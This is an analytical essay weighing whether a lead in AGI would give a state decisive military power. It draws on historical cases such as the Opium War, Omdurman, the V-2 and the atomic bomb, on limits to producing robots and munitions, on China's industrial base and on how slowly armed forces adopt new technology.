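In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do almost anything. He says they make policy impossible to discuss, because for every countermeasure someone can imagine another ability that defeats it. If a country disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, for instance, the AI might blackmail or brainwash the people who run it. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along.

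He proposes that no AI will break the laws of physics, for example by travelling faster than light, or predict a truly random choice. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide where to attack, an AI can't know the result before the general gives the order, because it has no way to get the detailed information about the toss that it would need. Predicting wars is hard for the same reason. Whether the United States and China will fight in a given year depends on an enormous number of small events and decisions, many of which no observer can see. An AI might estimate the probability, but there is no record of similar wars to check the estimate against, so its users couldn't easily tell whether it was any better than their own.

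Fearon also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND, which discusses limits from physics and from computational complexity. The complexity limits exist because the number of calculations needed to solve some problems exactly grows so quickly with the size of the problem that, past a certain point, no computer could finish in a useful time, however good its programs. A superintelligence would often have to settle for an approximate answer, as people do.

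An approximate answer might be good enough to win a war. Aschenbrenner writes that "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage". The coalition's edge in the 1991 Gulf War came from better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, all well within the laws of physics. Fearon's general can keep his choice secret until he gives the order, but his tanks must then cross open ground, where better sensors will find them.

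The limits on prediction matter much more when a plan has to work the first time. A state that attacked a rival's nuclear forces would need great confidence in thousands of steps that it could never rehearse together, and one bad estimate could let the rival destroy one of its cities. In a conventional war, the state could survive some failures and learn from them.

Fearon's argument about putting ideas into practice also applies to ordinary weapons. He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be manufactured and then adopted by an armed force, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things they don't share. He suspects that the state that gains the most militarily from AGI may be the one that uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He thinks this would depend more on the quality of the state's government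 and society than on the AI.

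## What new weapons have done in past wars

Past wars offer some evidence of what would happen if faster research did give one state weapons that its rival lacked. In the nineteenth century, British forces with steamships and machine guns won extremely one-sided victories in China and Sudan. In the two world wars, industrial powers introduced poison gas, tanks, jet fighters and ballistic missiles against each other, but none of these weapons decided either war. The atomic bomb, which advocates of the AGI argument cite most often, is harder to classify.

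### Steamships in the First Opium War

Britain went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials seized and destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. The most famous ship of the war was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer. The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century Britain, describes it as long, narrow and flat-bottomed, poor at sea but perfect for coasts and rivers. On 7 January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped destroy a fleet of Chinese war junks near Canton, a scene shown in a print at Royal Museums Greenwich.

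By the end of the First Opium War, 14 of the 48 British warships on the Chinese coast were steamers. They could move upriver against wind and current and tow sailing ships that carried heavier guns. In 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze, blocked the canal that took grain to Beijing, and anchored off Nanjing. The Chinese government then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars. Britain lost about 70 men in battle, though disease killed many more.

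Britain's technological lead over China was large and lasted a long time. American steamboats had carried paying passengers since 1807, but Chinese engineers didn't build a steamship until the mid-1860s. Many Chinese soldiers still fought with matchlock muskets, bows and spears, so the British were ahead on land as well. Britain's aims were limited to money, trade and an island. It won the war easily and coerced the Chinese government, but it didn't try to rule China, and the same dynasty stayed in power until 1912.

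### Machine guns and artillery at Omdurman

At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener destroyed the main army of the Mahdists, an Islamic movement that had taken Khartoum in 1885. BritishBattles' *Battle of Omdurman* puts Kitchener's force at 25,800 men and the Mahdists' at about 50,000. Kitchener had 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns, including those on his river steamers.

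At Omdurman, the Mahdists charged in the open, most of them carrying spears, swords or old rifles. According to HistoryNet, British artillery began hitting them at 3,000 yards, machine guns stopped those who came closer, and they suffered 4,000 casualties in the first charge. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* puts their losses for the day at about 10,000, compared with 48 dead and 434 wounded on Kitchener's side. Twenty-one of the 48 dead belonged to a cavalry regiment that gave up its technical advantage by charging with lances and swords.

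The Maxim gun was 14 years old when Kitchener's army used it against the Mahdists at Omdurman in 1898. In 1883 the Mahdists had wiped out an Egyptian force of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, which had modern artillery and earlier machine guns but ran short of water in the desert. Kitchener solved the supply problem with a 385-mile military railway, described in War History Online's *Battle of Omdurman*. The Mahdists had captured modern weapons in the 1880s, but they couldn't manufacture ammunition of the same quality.

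Ethiopia, an African state that could buy modern weapons, did much better. It had imported tens of thousands of rifles and some artillery, mostly from Europe, and in 1896 it defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa.

### Dreadnoughts, gas and tanks

When industrial powers faced each other, the side with the new weapon usually had less time to use it. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships typically had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. It made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which far outnumbered any other country's. Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909.

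Britain's initial lead therefore lasted just under three years, all in peacetime, which is about as long as the longest lead in Aschenbrenner's argument. Britain also outbuilt Germany, and by 1914 it had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones. The two fleets fought only one full-scale battle, at Jutland in 1916. Britain lost more ships and more men but kept control of the North Sea. The case shows that a peer rival was able to close the initial lead, but not what Britain could have done with that lead in a war.

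On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released more than 150 tons of chlorine gas, which opened a gap several miles wide in the Allied line. German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Allied soldiers had improvised masks within days. Britain used chlorine itself five months later, and some of it blew back over British troops. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead.

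Tanks were more useful, and Germany built only about 20 of its own. Britain first used them on the Somme in September 1916, when about a third of its 49 tanks failed to reach the start line. At Cambrai in November 1917, several hundred tanks helped the British advance about five miles in a day. The British lost 179 of them that day, more to breakdowns and ditches than to German fire, and a German counterattack soon retook much of the ground. In March 1918 the German army made one of the deepest advances of the war with hardly any tanks, by using short bombardments and small groups of infantry that went around strongpoints. Tanks helped the Allies win that year, but of more than 400 that attacked at Amiens on 8 August, only six were still fit to fight four days later.

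### Germany's wonder weapons

Nazi Germany tried harder than any other state to save itself with new weapons. Between the spring and autumn of 1944 it introduced the world's first operational rocket fighter, jet fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, argues in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (2020) that these weapons came too early, before their engines and guidance systems were good enough. He disagrees with the popular belief that they might have won the war if they had arrived sooner.

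The V-2 ballistic missile carried a ton of explosives and flew faster than sound, so the Allies had no way to shoot it down. But it was so inaccurate that German crews could only aim it at a large city, and many missiles failed in flight or landed in fields. Germany launched about 3,000, mainly at London and Antwerp. Neufeld says in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (National WWII Museum, 2019) that they killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two per missile, while at least 10,000 prisoners died in the programme that built them. In one night, Allied bombers could kill several times as many people as the whole V-2 campaign did.

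The programme also cost about 2 billion marks, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, or half a billion dollars at a questionable exchange rate. That total includes roughly 300 million marks to build the research centre at Peenemünde, up to 150 million a year to run it, 450 million for nearly 6,000 missiles without their warheads or guidance, and a guess for launch vehicles, bunkers and fuel plants. The American atomic bomb project cost four times as much, but the United States had a much larger economy, so the burden on each country was about the same.

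Germany could have spent the money for its V-2 rockets and cheaper V-1 cruise missiles on ordinary weapons. Weapons and Warfare cites an American wartime survey which estimated that the two weapons cost as much in 1944 and 1945 as 24,000 fighters. Germany was producing 36,000 aircraft a year at the time. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked for British Bomber Command, recalled in The New York Review of Books that he counted each V-2 explosion as "one German fighter thrown away". Comparing the missiles to fighters probably overstates the loss, because by then Germany was too short of fuel and trained pilots to fly thousands of extra fighters.

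Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was faster than any piston-engined opponent when it entered combat in July 1944. But its engines needed an overhaul every few flying hours, and Allied pilots learned to attack it as it landed. Britain's first jet fighter, the Meteor, entered service the same month, so Germany had almost no head start.

Germany had a real lead in rockets. Dornberger (1963), a memoir by the general who ran the V-2 programme, puts it at about ten years by 1945. He had reason to exaggerate, but no other country had a comparable rocket. The Americans and Soviets caught up by capturing missiles, plans and engineers, and the Soviets fired a rebuilt V-2 in October 1947. Ballistic missiles became decisive weapons only later, when those countries gave them nuclear warheads and much better guidance.

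German officers won funding for the V-2 partly by telling Hitler that Germany was in an international missile race it could not risk losing. The Allies made a similar mistake about the atomic bomb. They started their project because they feared German physicists were ahead, but the German programme never came close to building a bomb.

### The atomic bomb and Japan's surrender

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. The bombs killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat*. Also on 9 August, the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-controlled Manchuria. Japan announced its surrender six days later, and historians have disagreed ever since about which of these events did most to bring it about.

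Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, writes that for the first 20 years after the Second World War hardly any historians questioned the atomic bomb's decisive role in ending it. From 1965 some asked whether using the bomb had been necessary or moral, but they still thought it had helped end the war. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), Wilson concludes that Hiroshima played "virtually no role" in Japan's surrender. He compares how Japanese leaders responded to the bombing and to the Soviet invasion, and finds that only the invasion caused a crisis among them. Japan's six-member war council did not meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima and a few hours after the Soviet attack.

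Wilson also argues that Hiroshima was not an unusual loss by the standards of that year. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), he said that American bombers hit 68 Japanese cities and that the conventional raid on Tokyo killed the most people. The ranking is doubtful, because the usual estimate for Tokyo is about 100,000 deaths, well below the 140,000 for Hiroshima. But Japan's leaders had seen cities burn before Hiroshima without surrendering.

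The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa takes a more moderate view. According to The Japan Times' *Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (2005), he thinks Japan would have fought on after the atomic bombs if the Soviets had stayed out, and would have surrendered soon after a Soviet attack even without the bombs. The Japanese army believed it could resist an American invasion as long as it held Manchuria and Korea, and the government hoped Moscow would help negotiate a peace. The Soviet invasion ended both hopes. Still, Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, that the bombs' impact can't be discounted.

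The emperor gave both the bomb and the Soviet invasion as reasons to surrender. On 8 August, before the Soviet attack, he told his foreign minister that the new weapon made it necessary to end the war, and in his surrender broadcast he mentioned a "most cruel bomb". Two days after the broadcast, in a message to the armed forces, he cited the Soviet invasion and did not mention the bomb. Wilson thinks Japanese leaders blamed the bomb because losing to a miracle weapon was less embarrassing. That could explain the broadcast but not the private remark to the foreign minister, so Hasegawa's position fits the evidence better than Wilson's.

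Even if the atomic bomb was the main cause of Japan's surrender, it ended a war the United States was already winning. Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant ships, could hardly import food or fuel, and had no allies left. It also could not retaliate against American cities.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. No state has ever had a clearer lead in such an important weapon, and American leaders hoped to benefit from it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected the bomb to make Soviet negotiators more cooperative. But when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. He then refused to compromise on Romania and Bulgaria, and the conference ended without agreement.

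While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. It did pull its troops out of northern Iran in 1946, under American pressure. President Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

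The most serious test came in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city from the air, delivering about 2.3 million tons of coal, food and other goods in some 278,000 flights, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

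The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. It may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the planes supplying the city, but he also had good reasons to avoid a conventional war with the United States. The Americans were also cautious and decided against sending an armed convoy to Berlin by road. They kept their part of the city mostly because they managed to fly in enough coal and other supplies.

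A shortage of bombs was one reason for the modest results. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50, none of them assembled, and about 30 bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. By the time the United States had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own.

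American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, using an American design that spies had stolen.

It is much harder to establish what the American nuclear monopoly prevented. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, but there is little evidence that Stalin planned one. It probably also made American leaders more willing to promise to defend the region. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain the choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons.

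In *Myth, Hiroshima and Fear*, Wilson draws the broader lesson from this period that nuclear weapons have very few real uses "even if you have a monopoly". But the United States had only a small stock of early bombs during its monopoly from 1945 to 1949, so those years support his claim only for an arsenal of that kind. The National Interest's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the New Logic of Nuclear Deterrence* replies that thermonuclear weapons, which the United States first tested in 1952, are at least ten times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, and that states now have them in large numbers. No state has ever been the only one with a large thermonuclear arsenal, so nobody knows what a state in that position could obtain.

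### Why single weapons rarely decide wars between equals

A long lead alone was not enough to make any of these weapons decisive, as shown by how long each opponent took to field its own.

| Weapon | Time until the opponent had its own | Result for the side that had it first |
|---|---|---|
| Steam warships, 1841 | more than 20 years | won the war and dictated terms |
| Maxim guns and artillery, 1898 | never made its own | destroyed the enemy army and its state |
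| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | under 3 years | no war during the lead |
| Poison gas, 1915 | 5 months | brief local success |
| Tanks, 1916 | 18 months, in tiny numbers | some help towards victory |
| V-2, 1944 | not until after the war | no effect on the outcome |
| Me 262, 1944 | none | little effect |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years (Soviet Union) | disputed role in Japan's surrender, few Soviet concessions |

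Germany still led in rockets when the Second World War ended, and Britain was well ahead in tanks until the 1918 armistice. Britain's lead was broader when it won in China and Sudan. It had better ships, guns, factories and finances than its opponents, and a bigger navy, so it didn't depend on any one invention. Its opponents couldn't make equivalent weapons even after capturing some. British commanders also had the transport to bring their weapons to the battlefield. Hicks's army, which lacked that transport, died in the desert. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had all of these advantages over Iraq.

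A rival with comparable industry and science can copy a new weapon, as Germany did with the dreadnought, or look for a weakness in it. American pilots couldn't catch the Me 163 rocket fighter while its engine was running, but it used up its fuel in about five minutes, so they waited and attacked it as it glided home. Armies can also change how they fight. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian who studied casualties over several centuries, found that armies spread out as weapons grew deadlier, which held their losses down.

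Trevor Dupuy considered technology very important but didn't believe it had decided battles by itself. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) notes that he thought the hydrogen bomb might be the one exception. *Technology and War* (1997) also sets nuclear weapons apart from the steady improvement of conventional ones, and credits them with the sharp fall in war deaths after 1945. If so, nuclear weapons have mostly kept major powers from fighting each other rather than helped one of them win.

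*War and Technology* (2009), from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, proposes that new technology "opens doors" but does not force anyone through them. The German gas attack at Ypres is a good example, because it opened a gap in the Allied line but too few German soldiers were ready to advance.

Wars between great powers also last long enough for total resources to matter. Neufeld dates Germany's defeat to 1941, when Hitler went to war with the Soviet Union and the United States while still fighting Britain. After that, a somewhat better fighter or missile couldn't make up for the Allies' advantage in manpower and production.

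### AGI as a source of many weapons

Advocates can reply that past weapons are the wrong comparison because AGI is not a weapon. Aschenbrenner expects it to bring a century of progress in every military field at once, and enormous industrial growth. On this view, the right comparison is industrialisation, which gave Britain steamships, railways, machine guns and the money to pay for them. Hariri and Wingender, in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023*, note that scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason a few European countries came to dominate the world.

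A state with many new weapons doesn't need all of them to work, so the V-2 alone doesn't show that AGI wouldn't be decisive. If a state had ten new weapons, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being decisive, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one was. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. By 1944 Germany had a jet, a rocket fighter, two kinds of long-range missile, a guided bomb and an anti-ship missile, and the same shortages of fuel, materials and skilled workers held back most of them. A state with AGI could have a similar problem if its factories or armed forces couldn't build or use new weapons as fast as it designed them.

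Industrialisation also did much less for Britain against other great powers than it did in China. In the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, Britain and France fought Russia, which was far behind them in industry. Their rifles outranged the muskets most Russian soldiers carried, and their steamships could supply the Crimea faster than Russia could by cart. They still needed 11 months to take the port of Sevastopol, and more than 100,000 of their men died, mostly of disease. They won a ban on Russian warships in the Black Sea, but Russia renounced it within 15 years. Germany and the United States also industrialised, and had overtaken Britain by the early twentieth century.

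The comparison therefore supports the AGI argument only if AI brings change much faster than industrialisation did. Britain had been building steam engines for over a century before it sent the *Nemesis* to China, so advocates who compare AGI to industrialisation can't also assume that it would arrive as suddenly as a single bomb. Aschenbrenner can answer that AI would compress decades of development into a few years. A lead of two or three years might then open a gap as wide as the one at Canton. But railways, shipyards and trained crews were a large part of Britain's advantage, so AI would have to speed up physical construction as well as invention.

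### How much a few cases can prove

Whether technology appears to decide wars depends largely on which cases are chosen, since the Battle of Omdurman supports the idea and the V-2 rocket counts against it. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into treating technology as the cause of events without saying so. Critics of that view can underrate technology by remembering famous failures like the V-2 and forgetting less dramatic inventions, such as radar, that helped the winning side.

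Nobody can say how much steamships or machine guns alone contributed to the British victories, because Britain was richer than its opponents and had a stronger navy and a better-organised state. A sample of wars also leaves out disputes in which the weaker side gave way without fighting, where a decisive advantage should have its greatest effect.

The V-2 shows that a ten-year lead in an important weapon is not always decisive, and Omdurman shows that a technical gap sometimes is. But such cases can't show how likely AGI is to be decisive. A fairer test would start with every war and crisis in which one side had a large technical lead, however it ended. Hariri and Wingender's records of which states had which arms since 1816 could help researchers find them. Very few would involve two nuclear powers, because such states have fought each other directly only in limited conflicts, such as the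 Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the war between India and Pakistan in 1999.

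## Producing the new weapons in quantity

Shortages like those that held back Germany's jets and missiles in 1944 could also hold back a state with AGI. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design has to be manufactured, and this applies to interceptors, the missiles that destroy other missiles in flight. In 2025 Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which Patriot batteries fire. In January 2026 it agreed with the US government to raise annual output to about 2,000 over seven years.

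Aschenbrenner imagines thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Production of the PAC-3 interceptor gives a sense of the scale, though it isn't built to stop intercontinental missiles. If production started at 620 a year and doubled every year, the total would pass a million in the eleventh year. During the Second World War, American fighter production multiplied by about 2.8 each year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Even at that rate, a million interceptors would take eight years.

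### Robots that build robots

Advocates expect automated labour to remove the limit that the number of available workers places on weapons production. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Robots could then build more robots and more factories, so output would compound, a process that writers on the subject call an industrial explosion.

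Forecasts differ on how fast AI would make the economy grow. At 30 per cent a year, which is within Aschenbrenner's range, an economy doubles about every 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, discuss the case for doubling every week. They expect three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that can copy themselves, and finally assembles products atom by atom.

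AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in 2025, describes the first two stages in detail. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and governments waive most regulations. Displaced office workers move there and follow the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with supplies from outside. AI 2027 supports this figure by noting that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

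By 2029 both countries have swarms of tiny drones, new interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. But neither country dominates the other, because China is only months behind and builds up at the same time.

Binder's estimate uses better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry holds. Binder uses these figures to estimate how quickly an economy could produce a second copy of itself if machines did all the work. Today's economy grows slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested all its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allows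 for construction delays.

He anticipates the objection that robots won't be able to do every job. He replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This is a good answer if most people can learn the remaining task, but a weaker one if the task needs rare skills.

The annual doubling is also a maximum, and a country preparing for war would grow more slowly. Making missiles early slows later growth because it uses output that could have gone into building factories. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He also expects the first doubling to take several years, since today's economy has few capable robots and not enough machine tools to make them.

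### Cheaper weapons and the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s without any progress in robotics. He expects the savings to come from design, paperwork and management, which account for much of the price of missiles and satellites.

Such savings would change the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would spend ten cents for every dollar the attacker spent, and a rival could no longer preserve its deterrent by building more missiles.

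But that example depends on the interceptor becoming a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would cut its price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even a tenfold fall in cost is hard to get from his evidence, which comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production. Suppose a company spends 40, 21 and 39 per cent on these, and AI cuts the first two by 90 per cent but production by only 30 per cent, because much of it pays for materials and manual work. Each $100 of spending would fall to $33.40, made up of $4 for research and development, $2.10 for administration and sales, and $27.30 for production. The $10 million interceptor would still cost $3.3 million, more than three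 times as much as the missile it stops.

| Cut in production costs | Total cost falls by |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 times |
| 60% | 4.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Rocket Lab would save less, about 2.5 times, because production made up roughly half of its spending in both 2024 and 2025, according to accounts compiled by edgar.tools.

Pimpale reasonably expects production costs to fall by more than 30 per cent. These costs include the salaries of quality and manufacturing engineers, and the price of each purchased part includes its supplier's own research. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where companies spend more on documentation and on staff with security clearances.

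However, star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers sell so few of them. A government that ordered a million interceptors would spread the cost of design and testing over all of them, so most of the price of each one would be materials and production. Automating office work would therefore help more with specialised satellites than with the weapons Aschenbrenner wants by the million. A state that did achieve an industrial explosion might not need a favourable cost ratio. If its economy were many times larger than its rival's, it could afford to spend $3 to counter each $1 its rival spent.

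### Physical limits

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast robot production could grow if demand surged at the end of 2027 and ordinary people still ran the factories. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. In AI 2027, production reaches 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. That figure includes robots other than humanoids. The scenario also assumes that superintelligent AIs manage production and that robots help build other robots. Denain and Rivière leave out both assumptions, which must account for most of the difference.

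The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's output of two of the main types would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 under strong demand.

Building a factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, so conversion would probably come first. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is much more pessimistic, and expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and the first 100 million to a billion robots.

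Drones need fewer special parts, and Ukraine went from small workshops to making millions a year. The world produced about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030, but think a billion would be hard. The billions of drones Aschenbrenner describes are therefore unlikely within three years of a breakthrough, though perhaps possible within a decade.

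Missiles and shells also need explosives, which robots can't assemble from car parts. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and a new plant in Kentucky isn't due to open until 2028. Chemists have known how to make TNT for well over a century, so better AI would help only by getting the plant built and running sooner. The US Army hoped to make 100,000 large artillery shells a month by late 2025 but was making about 40,000 that summer. Denain and Rivière estimate that combined American and European shell production grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

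New weapons must also pass physical tests. An interceptor test uses up the interceptor and usually its target, and it needs tracking radars and a large area cleared of ships and aircraft. Only a few ranges can host tests of long-range missiles, so a hundred new designs could not all be tested at once. Tests also reveal faults that designers miss. A tank for Rocket Lab's new Neutron rocket burst during testing because of a defect in material that workers had laid by hand, and the company postponed the first launch to late 2026, MarketBeat reported. Rocket Lab then switched to an automated process, so robots may prevent some of these delays.

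Energy and raw materials would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and then two years to double again. He thinks the world has enough minerals for a far larger economy, although cheap oil would run out. But a race lasting a few years depends on mines and refineries that already exist. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for drone motors and guided missiles, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

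### China's larger industrial base

China's manufacturing strength is awkward for Americans who expect AI to bring military dominance. In an interview transcribed by Metacast, the China analyst Arthur Kroeber puts China's share of world manufacturing at a third, about twice the American share. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* names China as the largest deployer of industrial robots, with 295,000 units, which matches the number Chinese factories installed in 2024. American factories installed about 34,000 that year.

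The difference is greatest in shipbuilding. Chinese yards completed more than half of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, and American yards about 0.1 per cent. These figures exaggerate the naval gap, because a tanker is much easier to build than a submarine. But American yards have been completing only about 1.2 attack submarines a year, while the US Navy wants two. China doesn't publish comparable figures for munitions.

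Aschenbrenner says, when discussing power for data centres, that "if there's one thing China can do better than the US it's building stuff". He notes that in a decade China built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He doesn't apply the point to his robot factories, which would also need power stations, construction crews and machine tools.

Binder argues that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives a country four times its rival's production. This is true only if both countries start at the same size. If China starts with twice the industrial base and begins the same growth later, the ratio of American to Chinese output is ½ × 2^(*L*/*D*), where *L* is the American lead and *D* is the time output takes to double.

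| American lead | Output doubles every 4 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.7 | 2 | 128 |

If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would let the United States produce twice as much as China. With a six-month lead, which is close to current estimates, it would still produce less than China. The lead would become overwhelming only if output doubled every few months. Binder expects a doubling to take several years at first, and China would stay ahead during that period.

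Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments may have an advantage in the industrial explosion, and that one could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. In one branch of *A 2032 takeoff story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, China wins a war of drones and robots by "industrially exploding harder than the US".

American proponents can reply that factories will matter less than the AI that runs them. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled away from the rest. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if the American share of world output rose as much as Britain's did then, it would go from about 25 to about 70 per cent. But he doubts that this would happen by default,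 because American companies would earn the most by selling their AI to countries that already have factories and workers. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if it has a large lead.

The US government could try to keep the AI out of Chinese factories. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that the United States leads in computing power and useful data, and that each reinforces the other. *Embodied AI*, a report by the German China-research institute MERICS, says that China's humanoid robot industry also depends on Nvidia's chips and software. Chip controls could therefore leave China with plenty of robot bodies but too little computing power to run them well. The controls would matter less if China made adequate chips itself, and MERICS finds that Chinese companies are quickly replacing other imported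 robot hardware.

The United States could also count its allies' factories. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies produce more than half of world output, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale. Allied governments would have to buy from one another even when Chinese goods were cheaper. Japanese companies, for example, have long made precision reducers, but Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers are already taking business from established suppliers by accepting lower profits and working close to the robot factories they supply.

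## How quickly armed forces adopt new technology

A state that had built new weapons in large numbers would still have to train people to use them, write war plans around them and decide which older units to disband. Critics of the AGI argument expect a state to lose much of its lead in AI while it does this. They argue that a country gains far more military power from using a technology widely and well, which takes decades, than from inventing it first.

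Slow adoption doesn't erase a lead if both sides are equally slow. Suppose the United States reaches AGI two years before China and each country then needs 15 years to absorb it. American forces will still finish two years ahead. But if China needs only 12 years, it will finish a year before the United States. The lead in fielded forces equals the lead in AI plus the rival's adoption time minus the leader's. A small percentage difference in adoption speed therefore matters more than a lead of several months when adoption takes decades, but less when it takes a year.

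### From a new model to a changed organisation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why adopting a new technology takes time. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the product, for instance to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations change how they work to adapt to it.

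Each stage has its own speed limits. Invention can slow down because researchers concentrate on popular ideas or lack computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly remove the limits on invention, but they say their conclusion would hold even if it did, because the later stages would still be slow. An intelligence explosion alone would therefore not refute their argument.

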